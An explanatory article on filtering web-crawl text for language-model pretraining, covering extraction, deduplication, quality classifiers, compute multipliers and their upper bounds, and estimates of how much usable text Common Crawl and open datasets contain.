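# How much training efficiency can come from filtering existing web text

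## Web crawls, filters and compute multipliers

Developers of large language models filter data by choosing which documents from a very large collection to use for training. The collection is usually a crawl of the public web, and much of it is poor material, such as menus, advertisements, strings of search keywords and copies of other pages. Developers discard most of the crawl. A model trained on the remaining documents can reach a given level of ability with less computation than one trained on the whole crawl. Computation is the main expense of training a large model, so a good filter saves a lot of money. Researchers can measure how large that saving can become for a fixed crawl if they have a way to count computation and a way to compare two datasets by it.

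### Pretraining, tokens and compute

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is typically a word or a piece of a word, as Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) explain in *The FineWeb Datasets*, which describes how the company Hugging Face built a large open dataset from web pages. During pretraining, the first stage of a model's development, the training program runs through billions or trillions of tokens. At each one it compares the model's prediction with the token that follows, then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. Web text matters mostly for pretraining, because the later stages, which teach the model to follow instructions or reason at length, use other kinds of data.

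Researchers measure the work of training in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. For a model with N parameters that trains on D tokens, the total compute C is approximately

C = 6ND

The factor 6 covers two passes through the model for every token. The forward pass, which produces the prediction, takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, one for a multiplication and one for an addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to change each parameter, takes about twice as many, or 4 FLOP. A model with 70 billion parameters that trains on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore needs about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The formula is an approximation, and researchers differ on what to count. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), for example, leaves some parameters out of N. Such differences largely cancel when two training runs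 use the same model and differ only in their text.

### One page's way through a pipeline

Most open datasets get their web pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that publishes a free copy of part of the web about once a month. Each copy typically contains more than two billion pages. Even an unfiltered crawl is already a selection from the web, because the crawler obeys robots.txt, a file in which site owners state what automated visitors may fetch, and gives priority to addresses near the core of the web's network of links.

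Each monthly snapshot comes in several formats. WARC files hold each page's HTML as the server sent it, and WET files hold plain text that Common Crawl has extracted. The WET text tends to include a lot of menu and footer text, and most large pipelines start from the HTML and extract the text themselves, as *FLUX* (2026) notes in a comparison of current designs. For the gardener's page, extraction should remove the navigation bar, cookie notice and list of related articles, and keep the pruning instructions. An extractor that is too strict also removes useful text, and later steps have only the text it keeps.

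The next filters need little enough computation to run on billions of documents. A blocklist of web addresses removes adult sites and spam. A small language classifier estimates the probability that a page is in English, and Penedo and colleagues keep pages that score at least 0.65. Their pipeline also rejects a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. The pruning instructions pass easily because they are written in ordinary paragraphs, while a page of product listings would probably fail. These rules are crude because they measure only the form of the text, so they can reject a poem with short lines and keep fluent spam.

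Deduplication removes repeated text. The gardener's page may appear in dozens of snapshots because the crawler returns to old addresses. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 2.14 billion pages, of which only about a third have addresses absent from all earlier crawls. Other sites may also have copied the text and changed the header. Exact copies are easy to find, and many pipelines find near-copies with MinHash. This method takes every run of, say, five consecutive words in a document, converts each run into a number with a hash function (a fixed procedure whose output looks random), and keeps the smallest number. The probability that two documents have the same smallest number equals their similarity s, the share of all distinct runs in the two documents that occur in both.

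One such number would be a very noisy test. Penedo and colleagues therefore use 112 hash functions in 14 groups of 8, and treat two documents as duplicates if all 8 numbers agree in at least one group. For documents with similarity s this happens with probability

1 − (1 − s^8)^14

which is about 5% at s = 0.5, 77% at s = 0.75 and more than 99.9% at s = 0.9. The pipeline then keeps one document from each cluster of duplicates. Designers also have to decide how widely to search. Penedo and colleagues deduplicate each snapshot separately, so the pruning page can survive once per snapshot. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a family of models with public training data, describes a search for exact copies across all snapshots at once, followed by MinHash and by a further step that removes repeated passages of 500 bytes or more from inside documents.

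The earlier filters leave a pool of fairly clean text. A pool here means the text to which a developer applies a given filter, including a raw crawl. The last filter is a classifier that scores every document in the pool for quality. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), a public testbed for comparing training sets, uses a very simple classifier based on the words and word pairs in a document. Its positive examples are answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, and its negative examples are random pages from the pool. The gardener's clear explanation resembles the positive examples, so it probably scores well. Li and colleagues then keep the top-scoring 10% of documents.

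Penedo and colleagues instead had a large language model grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a much smaller model to reproduce the grades, ran it on the whole dataset and kept pages graded 3 or higher. The amount of text that survives a fixed cutoff depends on the pool, whereas a top-10% rule sets it in advance. The retention rate is the share of a pool's tokens that a filter keeps, which can differ from the share of documents because documents vary in length. The rate means little unless the pool is named. For example, if the early steps keep 20% of a crawl's tokens and the classifier keeps 10% of those, the classifier's retention rate is 10% of the cleaned pool but only 2% of the crawl.

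### Loss, model size and the number of tokens

The standard measure of progress during pretraining is the loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. Lower is better. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and described their losses with the formula

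L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Even an ideal model would have a loss of E, because many continuations of a sentence are equally reasonable. The term A/N^a is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^b is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Researchers find the constants E, A, B, a and b by fitting the formula to real training runs. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, lists the original values as E = 1.693, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.339 and b = 0.285. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.09 + 0.14, a loss of about 1.92. Training can reduce only the last two terms, which total about 0.23.

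With a fixed compute budget, a larger model has to make do with fewer tokens. A run is compute-optimal when it splits the budget between N and D so as to get the lowest loss. To find the split, replace D by C/(6N) in the loss formula and set the derivative with respect to N to zero, which gives

aA/N^a = bB/D^b

At the optimum, a small percentage increase in model size would lower the loss by as much as the same percentage increase in tokens. If a and b are about equal, N and D both grow with the square root of C, so their ratio stays constant. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion with Chinchilla, a model that matches the example above, with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter.

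The ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter became the field's rule of thumb. It is only approximate, and one of the replication attempt's estimates was 25.6. But *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the ratio stayed near 20 under three different ways of counting the original models' parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, the training compute C for a model with N parameters is 120N², so 100 times the compute calls for a model ten times larger and ten times as much text.

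Developers often deliberately exceed the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Larger models cost more to run, so a company that expects heavy use can save money overall by training a smaller model for longer. Such a model is overtrained, meaning that it is trained on more tokens than is compute-optimal for its training budget. The 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in its main pretraining stage, or almost 850 per parameter. Papers on data often indicate the degree of overtraining with a label such as "7B-1x" or "7B-10x", for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on one or ten times the 20-to-1 amount of text. Overtraining matters for filtering because an overtrained model needs far more text to remain after filtering than a compute-optimal model of the same size.

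### Reading a compute multiplier off two curves

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) points out that training loss cannot be used to compare two datasets, because easy text yields a low loss whatever its value for training. If a filter kept only repetitive legal notices, for example, a model trained on them would reach a very low loss but be useless. In the formula, changing the text can change every constant, including E. Researchers therefore test the models on something outside both datasets, usually benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers.

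The compute multiplier converts such scores into a ratio of training compute. If a model needs compute C₀(s) to reach score s when trained on the comparison dataset, and C₁(s) when trained on the dataset under test, the multiplier is C₀(s)/C₁(s). A multiplier of 2 means that training on the dataset under test takes half the compute to reach the same score. The invented figures below are for models trained with increasing amounts of compute on unfiltered and on filtered text.

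| Training compute (arbitrary units) | Accuracy on unfiltered text | Accuracy on filtered text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 46% |
| 2 | 43% | 49% |
| 4 | 46% | 52% |
| 8 | 49% | 55% |
| 16 | 52% | 58% |

Plotted against compute on a logarithmic scale, the two columns form parallel rising lines. The horizontal gap between the lines at a given accuracy gives the multiplier. The filtered text reaches 52% at 4 units of compute and the unfiltered text at 16, so the multiplier is 4. The vertical gap is six percentage points, which is harder to interpret because the compute it represents depends on how steep the lines are. In this example it corresponds to two doublings of compute. On a benchmark where each doubling added only one point, the same gap would correspond to six doublings and a multiplier of 64. Measurement error also matters more when the lines are flatter. An error of one point in the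 gap changes the multiplier by about a quarter in the table, and by a factor of 2 on the flatter benchmark.

Real curves may not be parallel, as Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, stresses in a newsletter on software progress. Suppose the filtered text still started at 46% but gained only two points per doubling. It would reach 52% at 8 units, so the multiplier would be 4 at 46% accuracy but only 2 at 52%. A multiplier therefore applies only to a particular score or budget, on a particular benchmark and against a particular comparison dataset. It also depends on how the runs divide their compute between parameters and tokens. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* defines the multiplier for compute-optimal runs.

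The definition counts only the compute used to train the model, not the compute used to run the filter. The filter's share can be noticeable in small experiments. Penedo and colleagues used 6,000 hours of processor time on H100s, a type of AI chip, to score their 15 trillion tokens, while Li and colleagues estimate that a complete compute-optimal training run of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 3,700 such hours. But a developer scores a pool once and can use the result for many models, and filtering takes little compute compared with training a very large model.

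### Four kinds of better data

When developers credit "better data" for an improvement, they may mean any of four changes, and often several at once. The subject here is document selection, which means deciding page by page which parts of an existing pool to keep.

Changing the domain mixture means adjusting the share of training tokens that comes from each source, topic or format, for instance by including more science and less celebrity news. This can be done without judging individual documents. Olmo 3's developers sorted their web text into 24 topics and trained many small models on different mixtures to find good proportions. In practice, selecting documents also changes the mixture, because a classifier that gives high scores to explanations will raise the share of topics in which people explain things. Olmo 3's pipeline also makes selection graded by repeating high-scoring documents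 within a topic, rather than only keeping or dropping each one.

Rewriting uses a language model to rephrase documents, producing text that was never on the web. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* says that Nemotron-CC, a dataset derived from Common Crawl, includes one rephrased version of its lowest-quality documents and versions of its best documents in five styles. Rewritten pages can contain knowledge from the model that wrote them, and rewriting, unlike filtering, increases the supply of tokens.

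Developers can also acquire new text by crawling more sites, licensing books or converting other formats. Olmo 3's developers collected 238 million academic PDFs and converted them to plain text. Using a better extraction program is a borderline case of acquiring new text, because it recovers words that were already in the crawl but an older program lost or mangled. If a new model needs a tenth of the compute of an old one and its developers made all these changes together, the factor of ten does not measure the effect of filtering alone. Isolating that effect requires training runs that use the same starting pool, model and budget and differ only in which documents are chosen.

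## What the ceiling is, and a first bound from the share of text kept

Researchers measure a filter's compute multiplier by comparing two training runs that differ only in their documents. The ceiling is the largest multiplier that any selection of documents from a pool could give. Nobody can find it by trial and error, because a pool of n documents has 2^n possible selections and searching them all is computationally intractable, as Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) note in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. Researchers can only bound the ceiling, using the best multiplier in any experiment so far as a lower bound and an argument about how much the discarded text could have taught as an upper bound. Both bounds require first deciding which pool to select from, what counts as success, how much compute to spend on training, and whether the selected text can run out.

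### Four decisions that define a ceiling

The choice of pool matters because the pool is also the comparison dataset. In the earlier pipeline example, the final dataset is 10% of the cleaned pool but 2% of the crawl. Its multiplier over the cleaned pool includes only the gain from the classifier, while its multiplier over the crawl also includes the gain from removing menus, spam and duplicates. The same dataset could have a multiplier of 3 over the cleaned pool and 10 over the crawl.

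The ceiling depends on the measure of success because documents differ in what they teach. The best selection for a test of school science would include many explanations and few short stories, and a model trained on it would probably do badly on a test of how stories end. A single narrow test allows a very specialised selection, so its ceiling is usually higher than that of an average over many tests.

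The training budget determines how large the model is and how many tokens it reads. A selection of text that is ideal for a small model may be too narrow for a large one, or contain too few tokens. A shortage of tokens has a large enough effect that we need to distinguish between quite different kinds of ceiling.

### Endless text, finite text and endless compute

The simplest assumption is that the selected documents are a sample from an endless supply of similar text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* makes this assumption in its scaling analysis. The assumption was harmless there because one of the paper's pools, an already cleaned version of Common Crawl, has 24 trillion tokens, and the best 10% of them were more than enough for runs of up to 10^22 FLOP. But with an endless supply, a filter could keep one page in a million and never run out of text,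 so the ceiling would depend only on how good the best kind of text is.

Any real selection contains a finite amount of text. The best 10% of that pool is 2.4 trillion tokens, enough for a compute-optimal run of about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Mohri and colleagues put the pretraining compute of frontier models near 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of that size needs about 41 trillion tokens, so the model would have to train on the selected text about 17 times. A looser filter might well do better, even though the average document it keeps is worse.

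The ceiling at a given budget is the largest multiplier over the whole pool that any selection can reach, given only the tokens it actually contains. The ceiling is at least 1, because keeping everything is also a selection.

Mohri and colleagues ask a different question: how good a model can a dataset produce if compute is free? For a dataset S, they define

L*(S) = the minimum of L(S, N, T) over all N and T

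where L(S, N, T) is the loss of a model with N parameters after T training tokens, including repeated ones. In practice they increase N and T until the loss stops improving or they run out of compute. They compared a random sample of 670 million tokens from a raw crawl with five filtered versions of it. With models of at least 330 million parameters and long enough training, the whole sample gave a lower loss than any filtered version.

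This result is compatible with a large multiplier at ordinary budgets. With a strict filter, a model can reach a modest score using a quarter of the compute and still be unable to improve further. The filter has no multiplier for a target loss lower than the best the filtered text can produce, because no amount of compute reaches that target. A developer with a limited budget should therefore care about the ceiling at that budget, while L* describes the case where the budget is unlimited.

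### The reciprocal bound

A rough upper limit follows from the retention rate alone. Suppose that a share f of a pool's tokens teaches the model something, that the rest teaches it nothing, and that a filter separates the two perfectly. A model that reads D tokens of the pool then learns from only fD of them. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, build data quality into the loss formula in a similar way, by replacing the number of tokens with a smaller effective number. Here the formula becomes

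L = E + A/N^a + B/(fD)^b

where L is the loss on some fixed text outside both datasets. Write U for the number of useful tokens, fD. The loss depends only on N and U. Because C = 6ND, a budget of C spent on the pool allows any combination of N and U for which

6NU = fC

A budget of fC spent on the filtered text, where every token is useful, allows the same combinations of model size and useful tokens as a budget of C spent on the pool. The lowest achievable loss is therefore the same, so compute-optimal training on the pool needs exactly 1/f times as much compute. This ratio does not depend on the fitted values of the constants A, B, a and b.

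A filter that keeps 2% of a pool would have a multiplier of 50. If a model with Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters were trained on 1.4 trillion filtered tokens, matching it with a model of the same size trained on the unfiltered pool would take 70 trillion tokens, or 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 5.9 × 10^23. This reciprocal bound, one divided by the share of text kept, depends heavily on the choice of pool. A dataset that is 10% of a cleaned pool and 2% of the crawl has a bound of 10 relative to the cleaned pool and 50 relative to the crawl.

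The multiplier is exactly 1/f only if each run is compute-optimal for its own text. At f = 0.1, the optimum for the pool is about 200 tokens per parameter, since nine tokens in ten are useless. If a researcher uses 20 tokens per parameter for both datasets, the model trained on the pool is much too large for the pool's useful text. With both exponents in the loss formula set to 0.31, close to the average of the original values, the multiplier between two such runs is about 15 instead of 10.

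The upper limit of 1/f holds under weaker assumptions than this derivation uses. Training on the unfiltered pool for 1/f times as many tokens as on the filtered text includes about as many good documents, plus all the others. If the others do no harm, the resulting model should be at least as good, so the multiplier cannot exceed 1/f, whatever the shape of the loss formula.

This bound applies to one particular filter, and a stricter filter always has a higher bound. The size of the pool limits the ceiling across all filters. To train on D tokens without repetition, a developer has to keep at least D of the pool's P tokens, so f is at least D/P and the multiplier is at most P/D. For the crawl of 240 trillion tokens from which Mohri and colleagues drew their samples, the limit is about 170 for a run on 1.4 trillion tokens and about 6 for a run on 41 trillion. Repetition loosens the limit,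 because models also learn from a second pass over the same text.

### When the discarded text is worth something

Discarded web pages are rarely worthless. Let q be the value of an average discarded token relative to an average kept one. A token of the pool is then worth f + (1 − f)q kept tokens on average. Putting this quantity in place of f in the derivation gives

multiplier = 1/(f + (1 − f)q)

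Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, use a similar constant for the value of scarce target text relative to generic text, which is roughly the inverse of q. Even a small q makes a large difference:

| Relative value q of discarded text | Multiplier if the filter keeps 10% | Multiplier if the filter keeps 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 |
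| 0.05 | 6.9 | 14.5 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At q = 0.3, making the filter five times stricter hardly raises the multiplier. For a fixed q, the multiplier stays below 1/q no matter how little text the filter keeps.

The formula also works backwards, from a measured multiplier to q:

q = (1/multiplier − f)/(1 − f)

In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, two filters that each kept 10% of the same cleaned pool had multipliers of 4.7 and about 2.6 over the whole pool. With f = 0.1, these correspond to a q of about 0.13 and 0.31, which suggests that a typical discarded page had about an eighth of the value of a kept one under the better filter and about a third under the other. This is only an illustration, because the paper does not estimate q and its multipliers come from benchmark accuracy, whereas the formula is about loss.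 Since the pool was the same, the difference also shows that q depends on the filter as well as the text. The better filter had the lower q because it discarded fewer useful pages.

For text in much worse condition, q can be close to zero. Subramanyam and colleagues trained small language models on up to 10 billion tokens of web text, and replaced half of the tokens with random ones in a share of the documents that ranged from zero to half. They then fitted the data term of the loss as B/(D^b Q^c), where Q is the share of intact documents. The exponent c was about 0.40, and because this is below 1 they conclude that models tolerate moderate corruption well. But b was also about 0.40. Since the term can be rewritten as B/(D × Q^(c/b))^b, the effective number of tokens was almost exactly D × Q, which means the corrupted documents contributed almost nothing. In a parallel experiment on translation,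 which blanked out half of the tokens in the affected sentence pairs, c/b was only about 0.7. At that ratio, when half of the pairs were damaged, a damaged pair was worth about a quarter of an intact one.

### Value that changes with scale, and documents that overlap

The formula with q assumes that the value of a token is fixed, so the multiplier is the same at every budget. If larger models learn more from poor text, q rises with the budget and the multiplier falls. At f = 0.1, an increase in q from 0.13 to 0.31 would lower the multiplier from 4.6 to 2.6. The experiments with free compute suggest a change in this direction. The reciprocal bound would still hold, because any value the discarded text gains improves the pool and lowers the multiplier.

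The formula also assumes that a document is worth the same whatever else the model has read. In reality, a tenth good explanation of how to prune roses adds little to the first nine, even if no two share a sentence. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, found that such overlap matters more for more capable models. They compared the parameter adjustments that a text and its translation produce. In weak models the two adjustments were no more alike than those from unrelated texts, while in stronger models they pointed in similar directions. For n documents drawn from K equally common meanings, they derive an effective sample size of about

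n/(1 + rn/K)

where r, between 0 and 1, is the share of the training signal that comes from a document's meaning and not from its wording. With r = 0.5, a million documents drawn from a million meanings count as about 670,000, and no number of further documents can bring the total above two million. As r rises with capability, the same dataset becomes effectively smaller.

Overlap between documents can raise or lower the multiplier. A filter saves less than the average quality of its kept documents suggests if those documents resemble each other more than the pool's documents do, and more if the discarded documents are mostly variations on a few templates. Kazdan and colleagues measured similarity among 190 million documents of FineWeb-Edu, a dataset already filtered for educational content. In samples of more than about 10 million documents, close neighbours were much more common than the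 trend in smaller samples predicted. They did not measure similarity among the discarded pages, so it is unclear which effect is stronger.

### Text that does harm

The reciprocal bound fails if the discarded text makes the model worse. Then q is negative and the multiplier exceeds 1/f, because the pool has to supply enough good text to undo the damage as well as make up for the wasted tokens.

Repeated text can have this effect. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models on text in which 90% of the tokens were fresh and 10% came from a small set of documents, repeated many times. If the repeated tokens had merely been useless, each run should have matched a clean run with about 90% of the compute. At the most damaging number of repetitions, over a hundred, a model with 344 million parameters matched a clean run with only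 67% of the compute. This implies a q of about −2.3, meaning that each repeated token cancelled the benefit of more than two fresh ones. The figure is uncertain because the conversion to compute rests on a curve through six points. The worst-case loss of compute rose from 19% for the smallest model to 33% for the largest.

Junk can also reduce how much a model learns from the useful text. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on synthetic biographies. One eighth of the tokens described people who appeared often, and seven eighths described people from a set of 100 million, most of whom appeared once or never. Even with eight times as much training, which should make up for the junk under the reciprocal bound of 8, the models stored up to 20 times less knowledge about the frequent people than models trained without junk. With 80 times as much training, they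 still fell short by a factor of 1.3. But junk that repeatedly described only 1,000 people did no damage. Adding a special token at the start of each useful biography also prevented most of the loss, probably because it helped the models learn which facts were worth storing.

A real crawl is less hostile than this. Mohri and colleagues added random strings and documents with shuffled words to their sample, and the resulting penalty shrank or disappeared as the models grew. They expect lasting harm mainly from text that looks reliable and is wrong, such as many statements that the capital of France is Copenhagen. In a simple model of this case, a filter lowers the loss on the correct answer by

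−log(p + (1 − p)k)

Here p is the share of the relevant text that gives the correct answer, and k is the share of wrong text the filter keeps divided by the share of correct text it keeps. The filter helps only if k is below 1, and even a perfect filter gains at most −log p. A search of the crawl for documents related to questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, gives a rough estimate of p. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 documents per question supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it. That puts p at about 0.94 and the largest possible gain at only about 0.07.

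Accurate text can also do harm, at least in theory. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) analyses a simple classifier trained on examples that a filter selects by difficulty. In three of the four situations simulated, training on everything gave the lowest error. In the fourth, where data were abundant and every label was correct, a small set of hard examples gave lower error than the full dataset. Language models have far more capacity than this classifier, so the result may not apply to them.

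*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025) reports that a larger share of junk social media posts did more damage in all four models tested. But a larger share of junk also means less good text, so the trend alone does not show whether the posts were harmful or merely useless. A multiplier above 1/f seems most plausible for a raw crawl full of duplicates, and much less plausible for a pool that a developer has already deduplicated.

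### Finer rankings and smaller supplies

If no text does harm, a filter's multiplier is the average value of a kept token divided by the average value of a token in the pool. A better ranking moves the most valuable documents to the top, so a developer can keep a smaller share of the text with a higher average value. For example, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, ranked 3.7 trillion tokens of deduplicated Common Crawl text by quality, divided them into six bands, and trained 27 models on different mixtures of the bands. In their fit, a token in the best 5% has a value of 1, a token in the next 15% has a value of 0.40, and tokens in the remaining four bands, of 20% each, have values of 0.16, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01.

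The average over the whole pool is 0.16. The best 20% averages 0.55, which gives a multiplier of about 3.4, compared with a reciprocal bound of 5. The best 5% has a multiplier of about 6.2, compared with a bound of 20. These multipliers are again illustrative and are not results from the paper. Liu and colleagues assumed in advance that value falls exponentially from band to band, and none of their mixtures included the lowest band.

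The thinner slice nearly doubles the multiplier but contains only 185 billion tokens, compared with 740 billion in the best 20%. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with about 9 billion parameters, rather than 37 billion. Larger runs have to repeat text or use a looser filter. Sedova and colleagues found that longer runs favored a larger slice when they mixed small sets of high-scoring documents into ordinary web text. The top 5% gave the lowest loss in shorter runs, but the top 10% overtook it at about 5 billion training tokens. After 30 billion, the loss was 2.33 with the top 10% and 2.80 with the top 1%, which contained only 26 million tokens. The highest useful multiplier therefore depends on both how many good tokens a crawl contains and how accurately a filter can rank them.

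## Counting the text that exists and the text that survives

Published counts of the text in Common Crawl differ by about a factor of two, and the share of text that survives filtering ranges from under 1% to more than half, depending on where the counting starts. Much of this variation comes from duplicate pages, text in many languages, and differences in what text-extraction programs keep, rather than from the quality of the writing.

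### How much text is on the web

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, a paper from Epoch AI that they updated in 2024, estimated the size of three stocks of text:

| Stock | Median estimate (trillion tokens) | 95% interval (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100–260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130–2,100 |
| Whole web | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 |

The indexed web is the part that search engines list. Villalobos and colleagues used Google's index as a stand-in for it and estimated that the index has about 250 billion pages, with a range from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. From Common Crawl, they estimated that an average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and they assumed about 4 bytes per token. Multiplying these central values gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. The median of 510 trillion comes from a simulation over the full range of each quantity.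 Most of the uncertainty is in the number of pages.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the amount of text on the whole web from the number of internet users rather than the number of web pages. Using statistics from large online platforms, they estimated that users uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. They scaled this figure by the number of internet users in other years and added up the yearly amounts. The total includes text that search engines cannot reach, so it is an upper bound on the indexed web.

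Much of this text is useless for training. Villalobos and colleagues believe with 95% certainty that developers can use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without significantly compromising performance. At their median estimate of the indexed web's size, that is 51 to 204 trillion usable tokens. The percentages are a judgement based on two earlier studies, and they depend on which text is counted as the whole. One of the studies got its best results by keeping half of its deduplicated text, but this was only 10% of the original crawl, because ordinary filters had already cut the text to 20%. In 2024 the blog Educating Silicon guessed a similar range, 60 to 160 trillion tokens of high-quality web text in all languages, though its author describes the reasoning as extremely crude.

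Epoch AI's best-known figure is an "effective stock" of 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues (2024) explain in a summary of the paper that this includes the benefit of training on the same text several times, which raised the estimate by a factor of 2 to 5. Dividing by that factor leaves 60 to 150 trillion distinct tokens. Their original 2022 estimate was only about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text. They raised it partly because later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages, which are much more plentiful, could outperform curated collections such as books and scientific papers. The 2024 work remains a standard reference, and Mohri and colleagues cited it in 2026 for an available stock of 200 to 500 trillion tokens.

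For a fixed crawl, only the first row of the table matters. By these medians, Common Crawl holds about a quarter of the text on the indexed web. It lacks pages behind a login, most PDFs and many sites that assemble their text with scripts. No filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched, as Paris (2026) notes in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*.

### Why counts of the same crawl differ

Li and colleagues built DCLM-Pool, the unfiltered collection for their testbed, from Common Crawl. It has 240 trillion tokens in 200 billion documents. The token count is almost twice Epoch AI's median estimate for Common Crawl, even though the collection stops at the end of 2022. Li and colleagues left out later snapshots partly to avoid large amounts of text written by language models.

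Duplicates probably explain much of the gap. DCLM-Pool includes a page again each time the crawler returned to it. Epoch AI's figure seems to leave out most such repeats, because the 250 billion pages Common Crawl had collected by 2024 would contain about 440 trillion tokens at the average page length above. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an English dataset from the Chinese company Meituan that began as 184.9 billion documents from snapshots between 2013 and 2024. Removing every exact copy left 41.4 billion documents, or 22.4%.

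The choice of extraction program can also halve the count. *FLUX* reports a test of several programs on the same 10,000 crawl files. Resiliparse, which Li and colleagues used for DCLM-Pool, produced 279.4 billion tokens, and a stricter program called Trafilatura produced 136.7 billion. For English text alone the gap was smaller, at 54.6 billion against 35.5 billion. The extra text was not all useful, since small models trained on Trafilatura's output averaged 43.3% on benchmarks, compared with 40.9% for Resiliparse.

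The two estimates also use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Villalobos and colleagues found that common tokenizers produce between 0.2 and 0.5 tokens per byte. They used one from OpenAI, while Li and colleagues used one from an open model called GPT-NeoX. Given these differences, 130 trillion and 240 trillion are compatible estimates, and the larger number lies inside Epoch AI's interval. Neither is a good denominator for a retention rate unless the filtered dataset uses the same extractor and tokenizer as the estimate and treats duplicates in the same way.

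### What each filter keeps

Mohri and colleagues avoided this problem by applying all five of their filters to the same small sample of DCLM-Pool and counting the results with one tokenizer.

| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| English classifier only | 28.2% |
| Repetition rule only | 45.3% |
| Stop-word rule only | 50.4% |
| All RefinedWeb rules | 13% |
| Full DCLM-Baseline pipeline | 2.1% |

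The repetition rule rejects documents with too many repeated lines, paragraphs or word sequences. The stop-word rule requires at least two occurrences of very common English words, such as "the", "of" and "with". RefinedWeb is an older open dataset whose cleaning rules include these three filters and several similar ones. Li and colleagues made the DCLM-Baseline dataset by adding deduplication and their quality classifier.

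The first three filters remove many of the same pages. A page in Russian, for example, fails the English classifier and almost certainly the stop-word rule too. If the filters were independent, the three together would keep only 6.4% of the tokens, but the RefinedWeb rules, which include all three and more, keep 13%. Everything that passes these rules has also passed the English classifier, so they keep 46% of the English text, compared with 13% of all the text.

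The last two steps keep about 16% of the text that the rules leave. This is more than the 10% of documents that the classifier accepts, presumably because the classifier tends to favour longer ones.

The published DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of DCLM-Pool, which is about a quarter lower than the 2.1% from the sample. Deduplication probably explains the difference. The sample contains about one in 360,000 of the pool's tokens, so even a page with a hundred copies in the pool would almost never appear twice in the sample. Deduplication therefore removes much more from the full pool than from the sample. In a separate test by Li and colleagues, their deduplication method removed 26% of 76 billion tokens that had already passed the RefinedWeb rules. The close match may be partly luck, since the number of duplicates depends on the size of the collection, but an effect of this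 size is plausible.

Their method splits the pool into parts and removes duplicates within each part, so the number of parts also affects how much text survives. Using the same quality classifier, Li and colleagues projected that the pipeline would keep 3.9 trillion tokens (1.6%) of the full pool if they split it into 32 parts, but only 1.3 trillion (0.5%) if they searched all of it for duplicates at once. Models with 7 billion parameters trained on the two versions scored about the same on the testbed's main set of tasks, 40.6 and 41.7.

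### Open datasets and their pools

Most developers of open datasets have searched for duplicates only within parts of the crawl, such as single snapshots. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much of several datasets would remain after removing near-copies across each whole dataset. Educating Silicon gives a similar estimate for FineWeb (Penedo and colleagues). The column of distinct tokens below shows these estimates.

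| Dataset | Tokens (trillions) | Distinct tokens (trillions) | Pool | Share of pool kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb, first release | 15 | 3–4 | Common Crawl from 2013 | 6% or less |
| FineWeb-Edu, grade 2 and above | 5.4 | 1.1 | FineWeb | 36% |
| FineWeb-Edu, grade 3 and above | 1.3 | 0.2 | FineWeb | 9% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 3.8 | 1.0 | DCLM-Pool | 1.6% |
| Nemotron-CC | 6.3, including 1.9 synthetic | 4.4 | Common Crawl, 2013–2024 | 2% or less |
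| CuraWeb | 2 | no estimate | Common Crawl, 2013–2024 | 1% or less |

Where the pool is Common Crawl, the share is the dataset's size divided by the 240 trillion tokens of DCLM-Pool. This is a rough upper limit because the actual pools also include snapshots from after 2022, which DCLM-Pool does not. The share for Nemotron-CC excludes its 1.9 trillion tokens of rephrased text.

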